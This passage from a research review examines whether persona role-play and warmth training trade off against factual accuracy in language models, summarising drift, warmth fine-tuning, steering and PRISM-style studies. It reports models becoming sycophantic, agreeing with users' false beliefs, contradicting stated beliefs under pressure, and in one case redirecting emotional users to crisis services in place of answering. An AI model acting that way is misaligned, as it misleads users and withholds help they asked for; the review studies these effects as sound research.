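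This also means that some of the apparent fading could be temporary. A model playing a vampire has little chance to show the character in a reply about shortbread, but might do so again when somebody asks about the vampire's past. The same test questions followed both task-oriented conversations and interviews, so comparing the answers can show whether the fading lasted. The characters' personalities were closer to the default assistant's after task-oriented conversations, so the earlier messages did have a lasting effect. But on questions about the character's own life and expertise, the models declined about equally after both.

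The default assistant isn't stable either. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real coding session at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. The default assistant usually says it has no preferences, but after hours of coding, some models chose Python. Judges scored how assistant-like the answers were from 0 to 3, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 hardly at all. The size of the drift depends on the judge, and across a larger set of 57 sessions, judges from different companies disagreed about its direction.

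The models in that experiment became less obedient as they drifted. After the coding session, four Claude models often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction or formatting. When a fictional character fades, by contrast, the model moves towards the default assistant. Both results make sense if obedience is part of the assistant's character, because a model would then become less obedient as it moved away from the assistant in any direction. A conflict between role-play and instruction following would then be a conflict between two personas.

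### Obedience is not accuracy

These results don't yet show a trade-off with factual accuracy, because a constraint checker tests whether an answer follows a rule such as "use no commas", regardless of whether the answer is true. The analyst's answer about the 13th-month salary failed the check, but its content scores were almost the same as those of the answer that passed.

Across models, instruction-following scores are also a poor predictor of knowledge. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, list scores for both in 21 models. Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored almost the same on IFEval, a test of instruction following, at 83.5% and 82.4%. On questions that require combining several facts, Llama got 19.6% right and the Qwen model 32.8%.

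The same paper shows that following instructions can even reduce accuracy. The researchers took problems that a model had already solved and turned features of its solution, such as its length, method and keywords, into five explicit constraints. These should have made no difference, because the original solution already met them, but with the constraints added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 again solved only 96.7% of the maths problems and 85.0% of the multi-fact questions.

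Some of this loss would occur on any second attempt. In a control on the maths problems, the researchers reworded the problem to the same length without adding constraints, and six smaller models solved 93% to 98% again. With the constraints, they solved 87% to 91%, so the constraints themselves lowered each model's score by about 3 to 8 points. If attending to constraints makes a model worse at solving the problem, a role that makes it neglect the constraints could leave its accuracy unchanged or even improve it.

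The general tasks in *Persistent Personas?* come closer to testing accuracy, because the judge is instructed to put accuracy ahead of character. But this is the score on which the judge and the human rater barely agreed, and it also reflects how helpful and detailed an answer is. Luz de Araujo and colleagues distinguish accuracy from adherence in their example of a Socratic tutor, who is supposed to ask questions instead of giving answers. As the role fades, the tutor may start explaining things directly. The explanations could all be correct, but the student would no longer get the kind of lesson the role was meant to provide.

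Their method could test accuracy directly if researchers placed the same partial conversations before questions with known answers, such as those in MMLU, where some expert personas lowered scores in single exchanges. If a persona suppresses knowledge, accuracy should start below that of the same model without a persona and recover as adherence falls. If the persona only changes how the model answers, accuracy should stay level as adherence falls.

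## Does training a personality into a model reduce its accuracy?

Developers can also train a lasting personality into a model, and they often choose a friendly one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that five models made more factual errors after being trained to sound warmer, especially when users were sad or mistaken. The models also became more sycophantic, agreeing more often with users who were wrong.

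### Five models with a warmer tone

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers from ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to be more empathetic, informal and validating without changing its meaning or factual content. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers.

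To check that the training had worked, they used a warmth score based on GPT-2, an old language model. The score is higher if GPT-2 assigns a text a higher probability after phrases such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

The original and warm models then answered the same questions in free text: 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers made the medical questions more conversational, for example by changing "A 15-year-old boy" to "My brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o graded the answers.

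The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some were about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake, and others stated a wrong answer that the user believed. These are the gaps in error rate between the warm and original models:

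| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 points |
| Any emotion | 8.87 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 points |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the accuracy gap between the models, so sadness seems to matter more than emotion in general.

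### An average of 7 points and a headline of 30

The paper's abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the originals. The average increase was below 10 points on each of the four tests and about 12 points even for sad users, so that range fits only the worse combinations of model, test and message. The effect also differed a lot between models. Averaged over the four tests, error rates rose by more than 20 points for Qwen2.5 32B in its worst conditions, but by less than 10 points for GPT-4o in every condition.

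In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". That figure is the top of the range, and it presents a drop in percentage points as a percentage. With the average loss of 7.43 points, a model that was right 80% of the time would be right 72.6% of the time, or about 9% less accurate.

### What the controls rule out

A general loss of knowledge, reasoning or safety training during fine-tuning can't explain the errors of the four larger warm models, but it may explain some of those made by the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU and on GSM8K's school maths problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

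The warm models also gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, a difference of 0.32 points per 100 characters. But adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would reduce accuracy, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore not enough by itself to cause the loss of accuracy in these three models.

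The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of conditions. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported around 90% for Qwen and Llama alone, so the difference was probably less consistent in GPT-4o. The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o were also trained at different learning rates, because cold training was less stable, so that comparison is less well controlled than the others.

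Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in the original models' system prompts instead of training the models to be warm. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, but the losses were generally smaller and less consistent than after training. Making a model warmer can therefore cause errors even without changing its weights.

The cold control doesn't rule out damage from the fine-tuning, because an instruction to be direct might itself improve accuracy, which could hide the damage. Checking for such damage requires a model trained on the same conversations with their original tone.

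### Right on the test, wrong in conversation

On MMLU, a model only chooses a letter, so its answer can't express kindness, and the question doesn't come from someone who is upset or has suggested an answer. In a conversation, the model has to choose whether to correct the user, how firmly, and how to respond to the user's feelings. Training can change those choices without removing any facts from the model.

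The false-belief test gives the best evidence that this happens, because each model answered the same questions with and without the user's belief. Suppose a warm model answers that Paris is the capital of France, but agrees when the user suggests London. It must still be able to produce the right answer, since it did so when the user offered no opinion. Some answers would change between attempts by chance, but that doesn't explain why the warm models agreed with false beliefs more often than the originals.

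Other research supports the view that agreeing with a user is separate from recognising a fact. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) steered a model away from sycophancy by changing its internal activity as it answered. At the strongest setting reported, sycophantic agreement fell to 9%, while the model still agreed with correct statements of fact 72% of the time. The two kinds of agreement also produced largely different patterns of activity. This fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on a persona can change what a model says while barely changing what it represents as true.

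Sycophancy less obviously explains the 7.43-point loss on questions with no stated belief, though some of these questions do suggest a falsehood. The Oxford Internet Institute's web summary of the study (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that it can't, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response" that can sometimes provide relief. TriviaQA questions rarely suggest a falsehood, and TriviaQA had the smallest rise in errors, but MedQA had the largest even though its questions don't suggest wrong answers either. The change from "a boy" to "my brother" may have prompted sympathetic answers, but some of the loss may have nothing to do with pleasing the user.

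OpenAI had a similar gap between tests and conversation in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o partly to improve its default personality. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that its pre-launch evaluations had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It had not explicitly tested for sycophancy in its hands-on checks, though some testers were uneasy about the change in tone.

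### Is it the warmth or the fine-tuning?

The main criticism of the warmth study comes from Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, who added the missing neutral control. They prepared 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on them. One version of each model learned from the original answers and another from answers rewritten with the warmth instructions from the earlier study. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests that both teams used:

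| Model | TruthfulQA, neutral | TruthfulQA, warm | TriviaQA, neutral | TriviaQA, warm | MedQA, neutral | MedQA, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

On average, the neutral models lost 6.3 points and the warm ones lost 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the losses came from the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not from warmth. The evidence supports this conclusion for these small models and these tests.

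Shi and colleagues' result doesn't overturn the finding that cold training on similar conversations caused little or no loss of accuracy in larger models. The only model of this size in the earlier study was also the only one to lose accuracy on MMLU, so small models may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which gave the training more opportunity to reduce accuracy.

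The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas warmth had its largest effects when models wrote free-text answers to users who were sad or mistaken. Their separate sycophancy test couldn't show much of a decline, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time. Adding a neutral control for the larger models, and testing with free-text answers and users who state false beliefs, would settle more of the disagreement.

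Shi and colleagues did test emotional messages, using models trained on a different dataset. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 4 points for the original Llama and 5 for the warm one, and by 4 points for the original DeepSeek model and 1 for the warm one, so warmth did not clearly make the models more sensitive to emotion there. On a test of medical reasoning, the original Llama did much worse than the warm one, falling from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed emotional users to crisis services instead of answering.

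### Attempts to keep the warmth and lose the errors

Shi and colleagues used that different dataset to try to avoid the damage. Its 4,803 examples match the skills being tested, such as maths, medicine and emotional support. The researchers trained one version of each model to answer everything warmly and another to adapt its tone, with direct answers for maths, firm ones for mistaken users and warm ones for people in distress.

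With this dataset, even the uniformly warm models lost only about half a point on average across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. But most of its examples came from the training sets of benchmarks that the researchers also used for testing, so the models had trained on similar questions.

Warmth still seems to have affected honesty. On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes, the warm versions of all three models scored lower than the originals. The warm version of Llama scored 27%, compared with 50% for the original and 42% for the version with an adaptive tone. The warm and adaptive versions learned from the same user messages, so those messages can't explain the difference between them. This matches the original warmth study, where accuracy held up on ordinary questions but fell when the situation encouraged a false answer. However, the adaptive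 versions improved less consistently in empathy than the warm ones.

Prompting gave similarly mixed results. The warmth instructions from the original study lowered GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%, but a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content avoided this loss. The same warmth instructions raised Llama's score on school maths from 39.0% to 64.6%. The researchers think the longer prompt encouraged the model to reason, so this gain probably has little to do with warmth.

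Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote both the user messages and the answers in the training data. They made the user messages sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, and the answers warm and calming, to show the model examples of warmth without compliance. All four models they trained became warmer than the originals and less likely to help with harmful requests. When they rewrote only the user messages, the models became safer but no warmer.

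However, MMLU accuracy fell modestly in all four models, and the researchers didn't test whether the models corrected users' factual mistakes. Their method is a promising way to keep a warm model from helping with harmful requests, but it hasn't solved the accuracy problem.

### Kindness and agreement in the models of 2026

Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate partly because they tend to occur together. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites a finding by Shah and colleagues that more agreeable personas tend to be more sycophantic, with a correlation of up to 0.87. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), researchers tried to make a model warm but not sycophantic by changing its internal activity in two directions, one for each trait. Pushing against sycophancy still made the model less warm, even after they removed the overlap between the directions.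 But the model's internal states for high sycophancy were close to those for low warmth, which is surprising if warmth simply leads to agreement. The relationship may therefore depend on how researchers measure the two traits.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gave eight recent models separate scores on two sets of scenarios. A language model played a user who kept pushing for a preferred answer over five messages. In 390 scenarios, a judge checked whether the tested model gave in, flattered the user or made claims the evidence didn't support. In another 110, the judge checked whether the tested model acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respected their choices.

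With an ordinary prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of scenarios. Seven of them rarely failed to acknowledge feelings. Grok 4.6 was sycophantic least often and cold most often, which fits a trade-off. GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit it as well, because it was sycophantic almost as rarely as Grok 4.6 (27.4%) and almost never cold (0.9%).

A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic and colder. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. These are the results for two of them:

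| Model and prompt | Failed on sycophancy | Failed to acknowledge feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | under 2% |

The balanced prompt made both models less sycophantic without making them colder, so the ordinary prompt had not produced the best combination of the two that the models could manage. The accuracy prompt still produced the least sycophancy. The researchers had tuned the balanced prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Because the experiment changed only prompts, and its measure of sycophancy includes excessive praise as well as false statements, it can't show whether training these newer models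 to be warmer would make them less accurate.

Companies have tried warmth training on newer models, but they publish little about its effects. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes OpenAI's August 2025 announcement that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". The company said it found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. If those tests were adequate, they are evidence that a small increase in warmth need not make a model more sycophantic, but the announcement did not include the results.

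### Other personality traits and other methods

Warmth is close to agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) induced all five in small models by three methods: putting examples of each trait in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on answers that showed the trait, and activation steering. For steering, they recorded the model's internal activity for answers high and low in a trait, then added the average difference to its activity while it was answering.

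A classifier scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 1. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU and with GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants. These are the average changes over the five traits:

| Model and method | Trait score | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompting | +0.69 | −7 points | +8 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning | +0.74 | −7 points | −6 points |
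| Gemma 2 2B, steering | +0.39 | −26 points | −7 points |
| Llama 3 8B, prompting | +0.65 | −2 points | −2 points |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | +0.75 | −1 point | +2 points |

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning instils personality most strongly but reduces ability more than prompting does. The averages show this larger reduction only for Gemma on GAIA. On MMLU, the two methods lowered each model's score by about the same amount, and Llama's score fell very little with either.

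For Gemma, steering produced a weaker personality than the other methods and a much larger loss of accuracy. Steering it towards agreeableness cut its MMLU accuracy by 45 points. Unless Gemma started above 70%, that is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering probably disrupted how it answered rather than erasing its knowledge.

Another kind of steering made models better at following instructions but worse at hard reasoning tasks. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found neurons associated with each of five personality traits and strengthened or suppressed them as the model answered. They tested a high and a low setting for each trait in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All ten settings raised the average score for following instructions by 11 to 15 points and lowered the score on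 a set of hard reasoning tasks, by as much as 39.5 points for low extraversion.

High and low extraversion both improved instruction following and damaged reasoning, which would not be expected if personality were responsible. Changing the neurons probably had a general effect, with the trait influencing only its size. By contrast, Ji and colleagues found a large drop in instruction following when they assigned professional roles in a prompt. Among Qwen2.5 models, the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, so they may not carry over to the largest models.

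Prompts alone can also change a model's truthfulness while barely affecting its scores on standard tests. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, used prompts that assigned the model a personality through lists of adjectives. Prompting for high extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for Llama 4 and 9.4 for Llama 3, with little change on MMLU. Telling Llama 4 to be neither high nor low in agreeableness raised its TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points and lowered its MMLU score by only 0.9. That fits the link between agreeableness and false agreement, though the result is for one model.

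The low-conscientiousness prompt substantially lowered both kinds of score, but it described the model as "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless". A model that plays this role well should make mistakes, as it should when simulating a weak student. Combining low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism lowered the MMLU score by less than 3 points, so the effect depends heavily on the rest of the prompt.

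Training on something other than a Big Five trait can also harm one ability more than another. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that, in tests on three small models, accuracy in social reasoning fell by 8 to 14 points after training on one set of reactions. Factual accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

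Some developers use preventative steering to keep a model from learning unwanted traits. During fine-tuning, they add the model's internal direction for a trait such as sycophancy, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights, and they remove the direction afterwards. Earlier researchers recommended this method because it preserves MMLU accuracy. But *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models and found that the method still changed which requests the models refused, by an amount that depended on the trait.

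## Can a system be built to do both well?

A single system that improved role-play without losing accuracy would show that the trade-off isn't built into the task. The system should fit its persona better than the model it started from and be at least as accurate, and both results should hold for answers it gives in the role. Several teams have built systems with roughly this aim, but most tested only some of these conditions.

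### Switching the persona off

After finding that expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy, Hu and colleagues built PRISM to keep the benefits of personas without the losses. PRISM adds two parts to a model. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the model answers, and the gate is a classifier that decides, for each question, whether to switch the adapter on. The model generates its own training data, in five stages:

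1. **Queries.** For each of 12 personas, the model writes questions that should suit that persona.
2. **Answers.** It answers each question with the persona in its prompt and again without it.
3. **Comparison.** The model picks the better answer, then picks again with the order reversed. The persona's answer wins only if the model chooses it both times.
4. **Gate.** The gate learns to predict from the question alone whether the persona's answer won.
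5. **Adapter.** The adapter learns to reproduce the winning persona answers without the persona prompt.

The researchers compared PRISM with the original model, with a prompt that assigned the matching expert persona, and with ordinary fine-tuning, which used an adapter that was always on:

| Model | Test | Original | Persona prompt | Adapter always on | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 71.7% | 69.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
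| Qwen2.5 7B | MT-Bench | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 7.23 | 7.46 | 7.25 | 7.76 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | 8.74 | 7.16 | 8.90 | 8.99 |

PRISM preserved the accuracy of all three models and gave each its best MT-Bench score. If the published margins are standard errors and the runs are independent, Llama's gain of 0.53 is about three standard errors, but Qwen's gain of 0.20 is about one and could easily be due to chance. PRISM changed little in two reasoning-distilled models, because the gate sent at least 97% of their queries to the original model.

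PRISM preserved Qwen's accuracy mostly by leaving the adapter off. The gate switched it on for about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the harmful requests in the safety tests. Llama's and Mistral's accuracy barely changed even with the adapter always on, so the gate was hardly necessary to protect it. Llama did lose accuracy with a persona prompt, so the loss seems to have come from the persona text in the prompt, not the answer style it encouraged.

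PRISM therefore shows that one system can write better answers to some requests and stay accurate on others. But because it mostly drops the persona for factual questions, it doesn't show that a model can be accurate in character. A museum's simulated Galileo, for example, would need to stay in character when a child asked about Jupiter. In addition, MT-Bench scores the general quality of an answer, not how well it fits a persona.

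Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to a model's internal activity in *PERSONA*. Before each reply, the model predicts how much of each Big Five trait the situation calls for, and the method steers its activity by that amount. This scored 9.60 on a personality test, almost the same as fine-tuning (9.61). They report that accuracy on MMLU and TruthfulQA held steady or rose slightly, whereas fixed steering had reduced accuracy in the experiment by Handa and colleagues. But the method applied almost no steering on MMLU questions, so it too preserved accuracy largely by not applying the personality.

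### Training a model to be right in many voices

The best evidence against a necessary trade-off comes from Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), who kept the persona active in *PerMix-RLVR*. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for correct final answers, and they added a randomly drawn persona to each maths problem. They then tested the model with 16 personas it hadn't seen in training, and measured how consistently it stayed in character on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark.

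| Training | GSM8K maths | MATH500 (harder maths) | MATH500, worst to best persona | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 42.5% | 28.6% to 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Imitating solutions written in character | 78.7% | 37.4% | 24.8% to 41.2% | 3.31 |
| Rewards, without personas | 86.1% | 46.8% | 34.0% to 49.6% | 3.06 |
| Rewards, with personas | 86.4% | 47.1% | 41.0% to 48.6% | 3.41 |

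Training using rewards with personas improved both role-play and accuracy. Starting from the same model, imitating in-character solutions improved role-play but reduced accuracy, while rewards without personas improved accuracy but reduced role-play. From those last two results alone, the abilities might have seemed to conflict.

Oh and colleagues explain the effect on accuracy with a simplified model of training. If the original model solves a problem with probability *μ* in some persona, ideal training raises this to

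*kμ* ÷ (*kμ* + 1 − *μ*),

where *k* is greater than 1 and reflects how strongly training favours correct solutions. Suppose *k* is 9, and the model is right 50% of the time as an engineer and 25% as a carpenter. After training, it would be right 90% of the time as an engineer and 75% as a carpenter. The weaker persona gains more, so the gap narrows from 25 points to 15. The same thing happened on MATH500, where accuracy with the worst persona rose by 12.4 points and accuracy with the best by only 2.6.

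The reward depends only on the final answer, so the formula doesn't explain the better role-play. Oh and colleagues suggest that training with personas teaches a model to answer correctly in many styles, rather than mainly in its default one, so it is less likely to abandon the role.

This result comes close to the counterexample, but the accuracy tests covered maths, which depends more on reasoning than on recalling facts. The role-play score also came from separate questions, so we don't know whether the correct maths answers were in character.

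### One path to decide and another to speak

Another approach is to run the model twice for each reply, once to work out what to do and once to say it in character. Nakatsu and Wang (2026) tested this in *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, using small models on a laptop. The first run receives only the user's latest request and some basic facts about the user. The second receives the character description, the whole conversation and a list of actions that the reply must mention.

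In one of the two test tasks, an exhausted user plans to have three energy drinks before pitching to investors. The right advice is to avoid caffeine, take a 20-minute nap and drink cold water, and the model has to give it as one of two anime characters, Goku or Makima. In the other task, the user asks about the legal risks of promoting a digital token. A program searches the decision for keywords and scores it as

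0.6 × (share of right actions) + 0.25 × (share of key concepts) + 0.15 × (share of forbidden terms avoided).

The researchers made the prompt progressively more distracting. They first added an earlier conversation, in which the assistant had tolerated energy drinks, then a long, anxious message from the user, and finally extra examples of how the character talks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 20 runs:

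| Distractions | Decision score, one path | Decision score, two paths | Right actions mentioned aloud, one path | Right actions mentioned aloud, two paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.669 | 0.655 | 50% | 63% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.450 | 0.655 | 47% | 78% |
| Also a long message | 0.219 | 0.655 | 8% | 38% |
| Also examples of the character | 0.150 | 0.655 | 17% | 60% |

With two paths, distractions and the choice of character can't change the decision score, because the decision path receives neither. With one path and no distractions, Llama scored 0.72 as Goku and 0.62 as Makima, so the choice of character may have affected the advice. Still, separating the paths didn't improve Llama's decisions on prompts without distractions.

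The fall from 0.669 to 0.150 exaggerates how much worse the single path's reasoning became. With all the distractions, 95% of its replies lacked the structured fields the scoring program checks for, and such replies automatically score 0.15. When Nakatsu and Wang scored the whole text instead, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.38.

The persona path also did worse with the long message. The share of right actions it mentioned fell from 78% to 38%, even though its prompt listed them. It still mentioned more than the single path did, but the single path wasn't given the list. The list also came from fixed rules rather than from the decision path's answer, so the experiment didn't test whether a good decision by the model would reach the user.

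Hiding the conversation from the decision path can also remove useful information. When the decision path had access to the earlier conversation, Llama's score rose from 0.655 to 0.798, because the assistant had also recommended a nap and ice water. But with the same information, the smaller Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 0.695 to 0.182.

Nakatsu and Wang's results show that a persona can't corrupt a decision made without it. But they measured neither factual accuracy nor persona adherence, so their results don't show that the final reply is both true and in character.

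### Adding the style last

*Test-Time-Matching* (Zhan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) divides role-play into personality, memory and style. The model first writes a plain reply based on the character's personality and background. It then looks up relevant details in a database made from the character's book and uses them to correct or expand the reply. Finally, it finds similar lines the character speaks in the book and rewrites the reply in that style, sentence by sentence.

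In one example, a user wakes up with a headache and asks Dumbledore where they are. The plain reply is that they are in the headmaster's office. The memory step adds that Minerva found them near the Whomping Willow, and the style step changes "You are safe" to "You are quite safe, I assure you".

Twelve general participants and five linguistics experts rated conversations with six characters from novels. These are their average scores out of 10 for Qwen3-32B with an ordinary prompt and with Test-Time-Matching:

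| Quality | General participants | Linguistics experts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the persona | 6.50 → 7.26 | 5.43 → 6.43 |
| Accuracy of knowledge | 6.57 → 7.49 | 7.37 → 7.60 |
| Quality of conversation | 6.43 → 7.07 | 6.00 → 6.30 |

Persona adherence and "accuracy of knowledge" both improved, but the second measure covered knowledge of the role. Zhan and colleagues didn't test factual accuracy about the real world. They also generated only one conversation per character with each method, and the same people rated all three qualities, so their opinion of one quality could have affected their ratings of the others.

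Splitting up the steps can introduce new errors. Zhan and colleagues found that the style step can change a reply's meaning, especially when the book contains few suitable lines to imitate. In one Dumbledore reply, the style step changed a serpent that "was silenced" into one that "slumbers". The memory database also covers the whole book, so without something like Zhang's perception filter, a character may use facts that only the narrator knows.

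### Strengthening the persona word by word

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, keep a single path but adjust the model's choice of words. Their method, Persona Dynamic Decoding, starts with a draft reply and calculates how much each item in the character's profile contributed to it:

importance = log(probability of the draft with the full profile ÷ probability without that item).

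Suppose the Monkey King's profile says he dislikes being restrained, and the draft is four times as likely with this item as without it. The item's importance is log 4, or about 1.4, while an item that makes no difference scores 0. As the model writes the final reply, the method favours words that the two most important items make more likely.

The researchers tested this on CharacterEval. These are the changes in score, out of 5, compared with simply putting the profile in the prompt:

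| Score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of speech | 2.53 → 2.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 | 3.12 → 3.63 |
| Behaviour | 2.88 → 3.00 | 3.03 → 3.08 | 3.33 → 3.63 |
| Accuracy of role knowledge | 2.72 → 2.68 | 2.96 → 2.93 | 2.95 → 3.03 |
| Avoiding knowledge the character shouldn't have | 2.44 → 3.03 | 2.99 → 2.99 | 3.37 → 3.40 |

All three models spoke and behaved more like their characters, and the accuracy of their role knowledge barely changed. This is some evidence that a stronger persona doesn't have to distort what a model says about the character. But Liu and colleagues didn't measure real-world accuracy either, so the method could make a character more convincing and less truthful.

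### The price of separation

Most of these methods need extra computation for every reply. Using two paths raised Llama's response time from 18.2 to 28.2 seconds, though a second character can comment on the same decision without repeating the first step. Persona Dynamic Decoding calculates each word's probabilities three times, once with the full profile and once with each of the two chosen items removed. Test-Time-Matching needs at least three calls to the model before it starts on the style, whereas MRPrompt puts all its steps in one prompt.

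PRISM and the training method of Oh and colleagues avoid most of this overhead when the model is used, but both require training the model first. Training PRISM's gate and adapter on 600 examples took about 45 minutes on one processor, not counting the time to generate the examples.

### When the role calls for a false answer

In all of these systems, the developer still has to decide what the medieval physician should say about plague, though separating content from style makes that choice explicit. In a two-path system, the answer depends on which knowledge the decision path uses. If it uses modern medicine, the persona path can only put the modern answer into period English. If it uses the physician's beliefs, the reply will be in character but false. Test-Time-Matching uses the character's beliefs, since the character's personality and memory determine the content before the style is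 added.

Training that rewards correct answers could even make some roles harder to play. A model playing a failing pupil would be rewarded for getting the sum right but not for making a believable mistake. Oh and colleagues found a hint of this when they compared two models playing a kindergartener on maths problems. Only Qwen3-32B had been through this kind of training, and a judge found it less childlike than Llama 3.1 8B in 50.2% of comparisons and more childlike in 33.0%. The models differ in many other ways, so the training may not be the cause. But a developer who wants a simulated pupil to make realistic mistakes would need to reward the mistakes such a pupil makes.

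## Can one scale of capability describe these results?

People often rank language models on a single scale, since a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind it, which places each language model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Comparing the two predicts the language model's score on the benchmark. If role-play and factual accuracy both depended on this one capability, the index would predict both, and the better model at one would nearly always be better at the other.

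### How to find a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. Researchers now apply the same analysis to language models, using each model's scores on a set of tests in place of a person's.

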